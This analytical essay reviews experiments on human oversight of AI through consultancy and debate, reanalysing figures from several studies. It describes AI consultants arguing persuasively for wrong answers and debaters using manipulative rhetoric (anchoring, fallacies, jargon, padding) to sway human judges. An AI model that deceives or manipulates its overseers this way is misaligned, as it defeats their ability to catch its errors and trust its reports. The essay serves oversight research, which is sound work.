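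The biggest difference is that nobody suspects an instrument, such as an engine fire alarm, of having a motive. In the earlier formula for reliability, everyone sets h, the chance that the source is being honest, at 100% and doubts only its competence. That is reasonable for an instrument, but in a consultancy it would lead a judge to look for signs that the AI is malfunctioning. An AI that knows the right answer and argues skillfully for the wrong one may not show any.

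## Reviewers told the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on open consultancy, in which an AI consultant picks which answer to support and argues for it. Because the model gives its own best answer, it is closer to an instrument than to an advocate, even though it argues. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

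The paper exists in two versions. The longer one, from 2025, treats both experiments in full. The shorter one appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. It reduces the first experiment to a brief preliminary study and claims less. In it, Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols, so their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". (Scalable oversight means supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors.)

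### Questioning the model

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered unaided, then chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet, and answered again. (The longer version's introduction to the experiment names GPT-4, but its methods section and the AAAI version both give GPT-3.5.)

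A tutorial taught participants to cross-examine the model. They could ask about single facts, ask whether each answer was true or false in separate questions, or reset the conversation so that the model wouldn't stay consistent with an earlier mistake. Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
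| Participants after the chat | 71% |
| – without the two arguments | 69% |
| – with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model made people much more accurate, but they would have done better still by asking it once and copying its answer.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, or 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the 576 questions that the model got right. Compared with copying the model's direct answers, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103.

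Even the figure of 72 overstates how many errors people caught. In 20 cases GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the chat, so people only had to agree with it. In another 12, the participant had apparently selected the wrong option by accident, already knew the answer, broke the rules by consulting an outside source, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the total, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Presumably the model also sometimes argued against answers it had earlier got right, so not all of the 103 losses came from misplaced suspicion.

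Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. It also made them more cautious, in that a participant who began at even odds would, on average, have ended about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. The benefit could appear only on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, so a 16-point gain on those would raise the overall score by just 4 points, the gap between 69% and 73%. An experiment of this size can easily fail to confirm a gap that small. The AAAI version reports only the overall scores, not the benefit on the model's errors.

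The arguments may have helped by weakening participants' belief that the model was objective. The instructions pointed out that at least one of the two arguments had to be flawed, so participants saw the model argue for something false when asked to. But the arguments also gave them reasons to choose the other answer, which might have been enough without changing their opinion of the model.

Offering a bonus made no significant difference. The researchers told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, but nobody earned it, because it was paid only if an AI that imitated a participant's questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, regardless of the participant's own answers.

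### Checking the answer online

In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, for $17.50 a question, on the same subjects: surgery, Lojban translation and two areas of law. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read a long answer by GPT-4 and gave a second estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

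Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. In one example, the task was to choose between two Lojban words for crying at a funeral, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each.

This guidance didn't help. Participants who had it scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The researchers then offered the remaining 39 a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let them stop when further research seemed pointless. People with guidance no longer did worse, but the bonus didn't obviously improve scores either, since people without guidance scored 74% in both groups.

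More worryingly, reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, and the research then raised their confidence further, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the people with the bonus. But they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

These participants did check, so a judge can come to trust a false answer because of how she checks it, as well as because she checks too little.

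### How research can confirm an error

The AAAI version quotes participants whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right.

How much a fruitless search should count depends on how good the search was. Suppose a judge starts out 75% sure that an answer is right, which is odds of 3 to 1. Let d be the chance that her research exposes the answer if it is wrong, and assume that it never casts doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing against the answer,

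new odds = 3 × 1/(1 − d).

A thorough search that exposes 80% of errors would raise the odds to 15 to 1, or 94%, while a poor search that exposes 20% would raise them only to 3.75 to 1, or 79%. A judge who searches poorly but reacts as if she had searched thoroughly will be far too confident. The mathematical guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on the same quantity, because anyone applying them must first state how often a check passes a false claim.

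Many searches in the experiment were probably poor. Experts reviewed the research questions GPT-4 had written for the twelve answers it got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. The figure was 55% for the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

People can also come to trust a wrong answer more after checking a part of it that is right. For example, a long answer to a legal question might state a rule correctly but apply it wrongly. A judge who looks up the rule and finds it correct may become more confident in the conclusion. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the AI's answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. The first 67 people were told to verify specific claims in the AI's answer if they had time left over, which may have encouraged this.

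A judge can also count the same agreement twice. She may trust a web page more because it agrees with the AI, then treat the page as independent evidence that the AI is right.

A reviewer can reasonably grow more confident in a particular false answer, because even a careful search can find nothing wrong with it. On average, though, reviewers who weigh evidence correctly should become less confident in false answers. The poor search described above would expose one wrong answer in five, reducing confidence in it to zero and raising confidence in the other four to 79%. Average confidence in the wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to 63%, but in the experiment it rose.

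Participants must have misread the evidence somehow, but confirmation bias isn't the only possible reason. GPT-4 gave just twelve wrong answers, on questions hard enough to mislead it, and the same web pages might mislead someone who had never seen its answer. In the longer version, ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%, much the same as everyone else. Their accuracy on the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong would be more informative, but Recchia and colleagues give only the overall figure.

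Scores varied much more in that small group. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone in it. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answer without the guidance. If each person who saw the answer without the guidance had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Their scores were closer together than that, which suggests that they mostly gave the same answers, as they would if they usually went along with GPT-4. Seeing its answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but a comparison with ten people who weren't randomly assigned can't establish that.

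Showing people the original source may be safer than giving them more AI-written text. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from science articles, about 30% of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had three relevant passages from it, and some had an AI's explanation of the answer. Both the passages and the explanations saved time. People with the passages judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. As with GPT-4's long answers, the AI had to justify an answer whether or not it was right.

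### The score a protocol has to beat

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether an oversight protocol does better than simple deference, which would have scored 75% in both of their experiments. Let a be the model's accuracy, C the share of its wrong answers that reviewers reject, and F the share of its right answers that they reject. Reviewers beat deference if

(1 − a)C > aF, which means C/F > a/(1 − a).

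For most of their rejections to be correct, reviewers of a model that is right 75% of the time have to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. In the first experiment, they rejected about 38% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, a ratio of about two. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but an overseer may not. In the first experiment, participants' judgments would do less harm than deferring to the model if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be the case when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

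In the best-known debate experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time, which makes deference much easier to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the consultants' own accuracy as a baseline, but its judges are weaker AI models.

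One earlier experiment did find that people using a model could beat both the model's score and their own unaided scores. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams, and the other was about long stories, with a limit of five minutes for each story question.

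| | People alone | Model alone, at its best | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

The participants believed that cross-examining the model had helped, and Recchia and colleagues drew on the participants' advice for the tutorial in their first experiment. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that participants had sent fewer messages before right answers to the exam questions (4.5 on average) than before wrong ones (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the model. A replication with a stronger model showed a similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

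A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people know a share s of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They would then score s + (1 − s)/4 unaided, and a score of 57% implies that s is about 43%. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57% of the time, as it was when asked plainly, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755,

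almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always know when they know, and that the model does equally well on questions they can and can't answer. Still, it shows that people could have achieved the whole gain without spotting a single error in the model's reasoning.

With this strategy, the gain over the model alone is s(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy. That gain is about 18 percentage points here. It would be about 2 points with a model that is right 95% of the time, and it would fall to zero once the model had all the information the person had.

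The reanalysis doesn't show that questioning was useless. People probably asked more about hard questions and also got more of them wrong, so longer conversations would be associated with more errors even if the questioning helped. The 399 exam conversations also came from only four people, so they are weaker statistical evidence than 399 independent conversations would be.

On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, yet people using the model still scored 10 points higher than the model alone. They often asked it for quotations and looked for them in the story. This seems to have been real oversight, and the participants had a reliable text to check against.

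Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, feedback that overseers can rarely expect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who received feedback followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, this gap disappeared. However, feedback probably explains little of Bowman and colleagues' result, because their participants were barely more accurate in the second half of the work than in the first.

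### Competence or neutrality

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments may have deferred to the model without believing that machines are neutral. The researchers had told them roughly how often the model was right (r in the earlier formula). A judge who accepts that figure doesn't need separate opinions about the model's knowledge (k) and honesty (h) to decide how much to trust its answer. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct", which is a fairly sensible reason based on the model's record.

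Belief in machine objectivity could still have had an effect in two ways. First, "most of the time" might mean 60% or 95%, and someone who thinks machines are neutral might assume the higher figure. Second, the statement covered only the model's final answers. A judge could accept that a quarter of them were wrong and still expect the model's explanations to present the evidence fairly, so she might not look for anything they had left out.

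It would help to separate these beliefs if researchers asked each participant at the start how many of the model's next 100 answers she expects to be right, and how likely its explanations are to mention evidence against its own answer. If the objectivity belief matters, people who expect fairer explanations should look for less opposing evidence and accept more wrong answers than others who expect the same accuracy. Screen recordings would show where they looked. Recchia and colleagues made such recordings in the second experiment, but used them to try to train a model to do research the way the best participants did.

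Those questions would only reveal a correlation, so researchers should also tell half the participants that the same text came from a human specialist who was right equally often. If people deferred more to the AI, the stated accuracy could not explain the difference, and a belief about machines would be a more likely cause. *Do People Trust AI Assistants* includes a similar comparison, in which people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. But the human advisers wrote their own messages, so the AI may have argued better.

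Recchia and colleagues used two models from 2023. Participants often caught GPT-3.5's errors because it contradicted itself, and the researchers doubt that reviewers could catch errors this way in a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors that don't resemble human ones, so experience of checking other people's work may be little help. To repeat the experiments with a current model and keep its error rate at a quarter, researchers would need harder questions, which reviewers would probably know even less about.

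## Debates judged by people with mistaken beliefs

Recchia and colleagues' participants caught more of the model's errors after reading its arguments for both answers. In a debate, each side can also attack the other's case, and a judge who hears an AI contradicted may take less of what it says on trust. Judges who start out wrong are a demanding test of this idea. They have the most to gain from an opponent's objections, but confirmation bias makes them more likely to ignore those objections.

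### What a lone consultant gets away with

In Michael and colleagues' study, where people played the experts, dishonest consultants fooled their judges about 40% of the time. Half the consultants were honest and overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have believed about 88% of the honest ones. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in these consultancies to consultants obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

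Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate. They made consultants more persuasive by selecting arguments that appealed to a judge, but accuracy also fell for judges whose preferences weren't used in the selection. When a consultant is right half the time, greater persuasiveness lowers accuracy only if it helps wrong arguments more than right ones. This is plausible if judges already believe most honest consultants, who then have little to gain from being more persuasive.

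The judges in these studies had no prior opinion about the stories. People who oversee AI will often have opinions about the subject, and some of those opinions will be false.

### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and recruited 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking germs in the air.

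Each judge first answered true or false. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two opposing debaters or one consultant arguing for a randomly chosen side, before answering again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. Judges had to rely on the arguments alone. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
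|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

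The paper's abstract also reports improvements of up to 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures compare judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy after consultancy, not with their first answers. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because the consultant made them less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

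Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from who judged the debates. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of these people to judge debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly better than the larger group's, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments.

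In the consultancies, judges readily went along with a single AI, accepting 84% of its right arguments and 63% of its wrong ones. When it argued against a judge's first answer, the judge gave way 60% of the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges who began with the right answer abandoned it in half of the sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one.

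Mainstream judges accepted 71% of the consultant's wrong arguments, and sceptics accepted 53%. The evidence for a difference between the groups is thin, because their accuracy after consultancy did not differ significantly in a regression that controlled for politics and experience with AI (p = 0.11). If the difference is real, it may be because people who trust scientific authorities also trust an AI that writes in measured prose and cites sources, while people who distrust official accounts distrust the AI too. Some of the under-scrutiny would then come from a general deference to authority rather than a belief about machines.

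### Supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things. In October 2026 they reported five experiments with 507 people in total. Of these, 92 judged a debate alone and 80 judged a consultancy. Each person saw only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

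Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to build reliable ones. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". Participants then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and lost interest. Someone who thinks the aircraft never existed is unlikely to believe in the ban. But the two answers were only loosely connected, since they were both true or both false only 67% of the time.

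Accuracy on the narrower question rose by about 16 percentage points after a debate, but did not rise after a consultancy. The erroneous judges improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the grounded judges improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's gain is statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

A judge who starts at 20% on a question with two answers would improve even if the debate only confused her, because guessing scores 50%. But guessing would also have pulled the grounded judges' score down towards 50%, and it rose. Confusion may account for part of the erroneous judges' improvement, but it can't explain why the grounded judges improved too.

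The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the separate results suggest. After the arguments, debate judges were 9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed by almost 19 points, and by a rough calculation, a difference that large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

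In a related-topic test, another 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general subject. After a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Knowing only which side won the debate would not help a judge answer this, but a judge who had learned that supersonic airliners existed could work it out.

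Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% from the ordinary debates. This is weak evidence, since the true difference between the two could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing. The instructions also contributed to the effect. Each debater had to argue from the general statement behind its answer, so a debate about the ban was partly about whether the aircraft existed.

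### Keeping right answers

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper credits debate with helping people correct their judgments. Both papers contain enough figures to work out how often judges gave up a right answer and how often they gave up a wrong one:

| | Judges who gave up a right answer | Judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |
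| Technology, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Technology, debate | 11% | 35% |

In both studies, a debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than a single AI consultant did. Debate had an advantage because judges who started with the right answer were far less likely to be talked out of it in a debate than by a consultant. The technology percentages come from small groups (only four people gave up a right answer after a debate), but the pattern was the same in the much larger COVID-19 study.

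A consultant who tells the truth corrects mistaken judges quite well. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges who began with a wrong answer changed their minds 75% of the time when the consultant was truthful. But when a consultant argues for a false answer, no one rebuts it. In a debate, someone always defends the judge's first answer. This protects judges who were right from being misled, but it also gives judges who were wrong a reason to keep their answer, which offsets the benefit of always hearing the truth from the other side.

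With AI judges, the second effect can be stronger. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief. Judges given the false belief became less accurate after a debate (from 13% to 8%) but more accurate after a consultancy (from 11% to 21%). Human judges with mistaken beliefs showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they held those beliefs less firmly than a model follows an instruction.

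Judges' confidence also mattered. Among people who began with the right answer about COVID-19, consultations overturned 41% of answers held with low confidence and 27% of those held with high confidence. This fits the earlier use of Bayes' rule, in which an AI's endorsement matters most to a judge who knows least. In debates, where the AI had an opponent, the figures were 12% and 13%, so unsure judges were about as likely as confident ones to keep the right answer.

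### Did trust cancel?

The direction of judges' changes fits the earlier prediction that equal trust in two debaters cancels out, so that only their arguments move the judge. After consultancies, a little under half of the changes in each study were towards the truth, roughly as expected if judges followed a consultant whose side the researchers had picked at random. After debates, 63% of the changes about COVID-19 and 83% of those about technology were towards the truth, which suggests that the arguments themselves favored the right answer.

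But the two debaters' influence can cancel out even if the judge scrutinises neither argument. She cannot agree with both, so even a judge who believed whatever an AI told her would have to choose. Fewer harmful changes of mind are therefore poor evidence that the judges had become more critical.

The technology experiment suggests that having an opponent helped the judges. Debate judges improved even though they read a finished transcript and could not ask questions, whereas consultancy judges could question the AI. In the COVID-19 study, where judges could ask questions in both protocols, two language models sorted the AIs' arguments by type. Debaters cited conflicting evidence on about two thirds of the claims, and consultants on roughly half. An opponent gave judges more objections to consider, whether or not they would have thought of any themselves.

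Neither paper reports how closely judges examined the arguments. The COVID-19 judges had to write something after every round, so Rahman and colleagues could count how often those responses challenged a specific statement. If judges did this more often in debates than in consultancies, having an opponent would have increased their own scrutiny. If they did it less often, they may have relied on the opponent to check the statements, as pilots rely on an autopilot to monitor a gauge.

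### Confidence worth having

Judges in both studies became more confident after hearing from either one AI or two. In the technology experiments, average confidence rose by 16 points after a consultancy and by 10 after a debate, but only the debate judges became more accurate.

Rahman and colleagues scored confidence with the Brier score,

B = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the judge gives to her answer, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After talking to a consultant, judges would have scored better by saying 50% to everything. The scale they used ran from 0 to 100, and some may have put down a low number to mean "I'm guessing" rather than "I'm probably wrong", which would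 worsen the scores in both protocols.

Judges' confidence after a debate also helped identify correct verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had judged a debate on the same question they answered, including people who went on to discuss it with others. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence and 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Khan and colleagues similarly found that debate beat consultancy at every confidence cut-off they tried. A developer could train a model only on confident verdicts, but an 85% cut-off would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

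One likely reason is that a debate lets a judge base her confidence on how well each side answers objections, which should usually be easier for the debater arguing for the truth. In a consultancy, a judge may grow confident because she has heard no objection, but she would hear none even if the consultant were wrong. Mainstream judges who stuck with a wrong answer about COVID-19 gained 20 points of confidence after a consultancy, compared with 10 after a debate.

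### Would people have trusted a human consultant as much?

Neither study asked judges whether they thought machines were objective. Rahman and colleagues asked how much experience the judges had with AI tools, but someone can use a chatbot every day without thinking it neutral. Carro and colleagues measured judges' beliefs about the debate topics but not about the debaters, whom they called "Debater 1" and "Debater 2". If some participants forgot that both debaters were AI, or never gave it much thought, their beliefs about machines would have been unlikely to affect their verdicts.

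Neither study included human debaters either. Michael and colleagues' study did, and its judges also did worse with a lone human consultant than with two human debaters. So people can be too ready to believe an unopposed expert even when no machine is involved. The belief that machines are objective might add to that tendency, but comparing debate with consultancy doesn't show how much. Comparing the human and AI debaters in Michael and colleagues' study wouldn't settle it, because the humans were better at arguing.

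An experiment like the one suggested earlier, in which judges in both protocols read the same AI-written arguments under an AI or a human label, could isolate the effect of the label, but it would have to be large. A standard rule of thumb for the number of sessions needed per label is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the average acceptance rate and d the difference to detect. If judges accept 60% of wrong arguments under one label and 50% under the other, n is about 400, or 800 wrong arguments in total for the consultancy half alone. The COVID-19 study had 230. Rahman and colleagues' judges each completed several sessions, which tend to resemble one another, so a similar design would need more still.

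### Easy questions and assigned sides

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple in structure. The questions were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, whereas a person overseeing an advanced AI might have to follow a long chain of reasoning. A judge needs no training in aeronautics to understand the claim that Concorde carried passengers. In a dispute about a step in a long proof, she might not understand the objection that would expose the error, so an opposing debater would help her much less.

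The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed participant could dispute that, depending on what she counts as an organ, and the researchers would label her mistaken. A few such statements would make debate look slightly worse or better than it is, depending on which side the judges found convincing.

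Another limit is that the researchers assigned the sides the debaters argued for. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe how judges do on average, not how they would do against a debater free to focus on the claims people are most likely to get wrong. Rahman and colleagues also assigned sides. In both studies, exactly one of the two debaters was always right, so a judge who rejected one side could safely accept the other.

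When two AI debaters choose their own answers, both may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested a version of debate in which two models each proposed a solution to a programming problem and a judge, apparently also a model, decided whether each solution was correct. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after a consultancy. They suggest that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

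The rules of the debate may be partly responsible. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports on experiments with code, logic and mathematics. The researchers abandoned the two-proposer format because the judge scored each debater only on its final answer, which gave the debaters no incentive to engage with each other. In the experiments they kept, a full consultancy produced much more false agreement than either a debate or a consultancy that stopped after the opening statement, so letting a lone AI keep talking made the judge easier to mislead.

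## Detective debates with manipulative rhetoric

A debater can also win by exploiting the way people weigh arguments, whatever the judge believed beforehand. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured how well this works by adding manipulative rhetoric to debates about detective stories. The rhetoric sometimes supported the truth and sometimes a falsehood, so the researchers could separate its influence from that of the evidence.

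### Four mysteries, 68 debates

The stories concern a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. Judges read each debate without reading the story. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, first to set out the facts, then to accuse, then to rebut.

In the necklace mystery, the thief is Fiona, a dinner guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose coat has large pockets, although the coat was hanging in a closet when the necklace disappeared.

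Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four tactics:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one early fact as the standard for judging everything else.
- Fallacies: the debater reasons badly, for instance by insisting that only two explanations are possible when there are more.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms, so that a small mismatch in a witness's timing becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
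- Length: the debater adds a second reason, with more facts from the story.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four tactics, two sides, two versions), which makes 68 in all.

The story behind each debate stayed the same, but the length tactic gave judges more evidence as well as more words. A judge who preferred the longer case may have been responding sensibly to the added evidence.

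The opponent's speeches didn't change. Its rebuttal answered the points planned for the manipulated side, not the words that side used, so it could not warn the judge that she had been offered a false choice. A debater in an oversight protocol could give that warning, and a judge might then resist the tactic better than these judges did.

### How far the rhetoric moved judges

The 369 judges, recruited online, each read one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. When the first speaker used a manipulative tactic, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% did. Half the difference is the average shift towards the manipulated side:

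(66.9 − 49.7)/2 = 8.6 percentage points,

with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant. Only about 75 people saw each tactic. If a tactic shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time, so the results don't show which tactics work or that any fail.

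In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a tactic. So the rhetoric seems to have helped only the second speaker, compared with a plain debate. That could be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates.

Judges were right only about half the time in both plain and manipulated debates, no better than guessing. In the briefcase mystery, 29% of the judges who explained their verdict had picked the culprit, although readers of the full story on the puzzle website 5-Minute Mystery suspected him more than anyone else.

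The design probably made it hard for the honest debater to win. A model with access to the solution selected the strongest plausible case against each suspect. A script set the purpose of almost every sentence, so the honest debater couldn't keep pressing on a weak point in the false accusation, which is how debate is supposed to expose a lie. The study therefore shows that rhetoric can sway judges when the two cases look evenly matched, but judges with decisive evidence might be harder to sway.

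The researchers also screened the manipulated debates by having six AI models judge each one. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Measured in the same way as the human judges, the six models shifted by about 25 points. The human shift of 8.6 points was therefore a response to rhetoric that had already worked on an AI, and a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But the screening is realistic in one respect, because a debater trained to win would also keep what worked and drop the rest.

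### Did speaking first help?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. The honest side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace mysteries and second in the other two. The comparison is therefore also between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

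If the first speakers happened to have better arguments, the AI models should have favored them too. On the four plain debates, the six models chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, which suggests that people did favor whoever spoke first. However, AI judges can have order preferences of their own, and four debates is a very small sample. Showing each debate in both orders would settle the question, and a protocol with several judges could do this routinely with almost no extra effort.

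### Judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. They were poor at detecting it. In manipulated debates, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% in plain debates. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the tactic.

Judges who correctly identified the more biased side had chosen it less often than other judges had (48% versus 63%). Perhaps they recognized its rhetoric as manipulative and discounted it. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have rejected a side for other reasons and then found it more biased.

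Recognizing the rhetoric may have protected these judges from it, but it didn't make them more accurate. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the other judges. The side using the rhetoric was telling the truth in half the debates, so a judge who turned against it whenever she spotted a trick would reject true accusations as well as false ones.

Familiarity with a tactic didn't help people resist it, and confidence didn't predict accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that confident verdicts after a debate were more often correct.

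### Heel marks and coat pockets

Of the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this difference comes from one story, so it may not be a good reason to encourage judges to rely on physical evidence.

| | Cited physical evidence | Cited something else |
|---|---|---|
| Necklace | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |
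| Quarterback | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| Other two stories | 2 of 3 right | 51 of 129 right (40%) |

In the necklace mystery, the decisive clue was physical. Judges who thought about the heel marks tended to accuse Fiona, while those who thought about opportunity tended to accuse the colonel. In the quarterback mystery, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Paying attention to the right clue helps, but a judge doesn't know beforehand what kind of clue that will be.

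Judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave reasons, so physical evidence did not protect them from the rhetoric either.

### Could jargon sound like neutrality?

The study doesn't show whether judges' beliefs about machines contributed to any of this. The questionnaire calls the debaters "Side A" and "Side B". The paper's account of the instructions covers the task, the bonus and the need to finish in one sitting, but doesn't mention whether judges were told that an AI wrote the speeches. The study also had no human-written debates, or debates labeled as human-written, for comparison.

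Two of the tactics might nevertheless work partly by making a debater look objective, though no known experiment has tested this hypothesis in a debate. Technical language can make an argument read like a laboratory report, and a long list of reasons can look like a complete survey of the evidence. Either could suggest that the writer is reporting facts rather than defending a side. A judge who already expects machines to be neutral might accept that impression especially easily.

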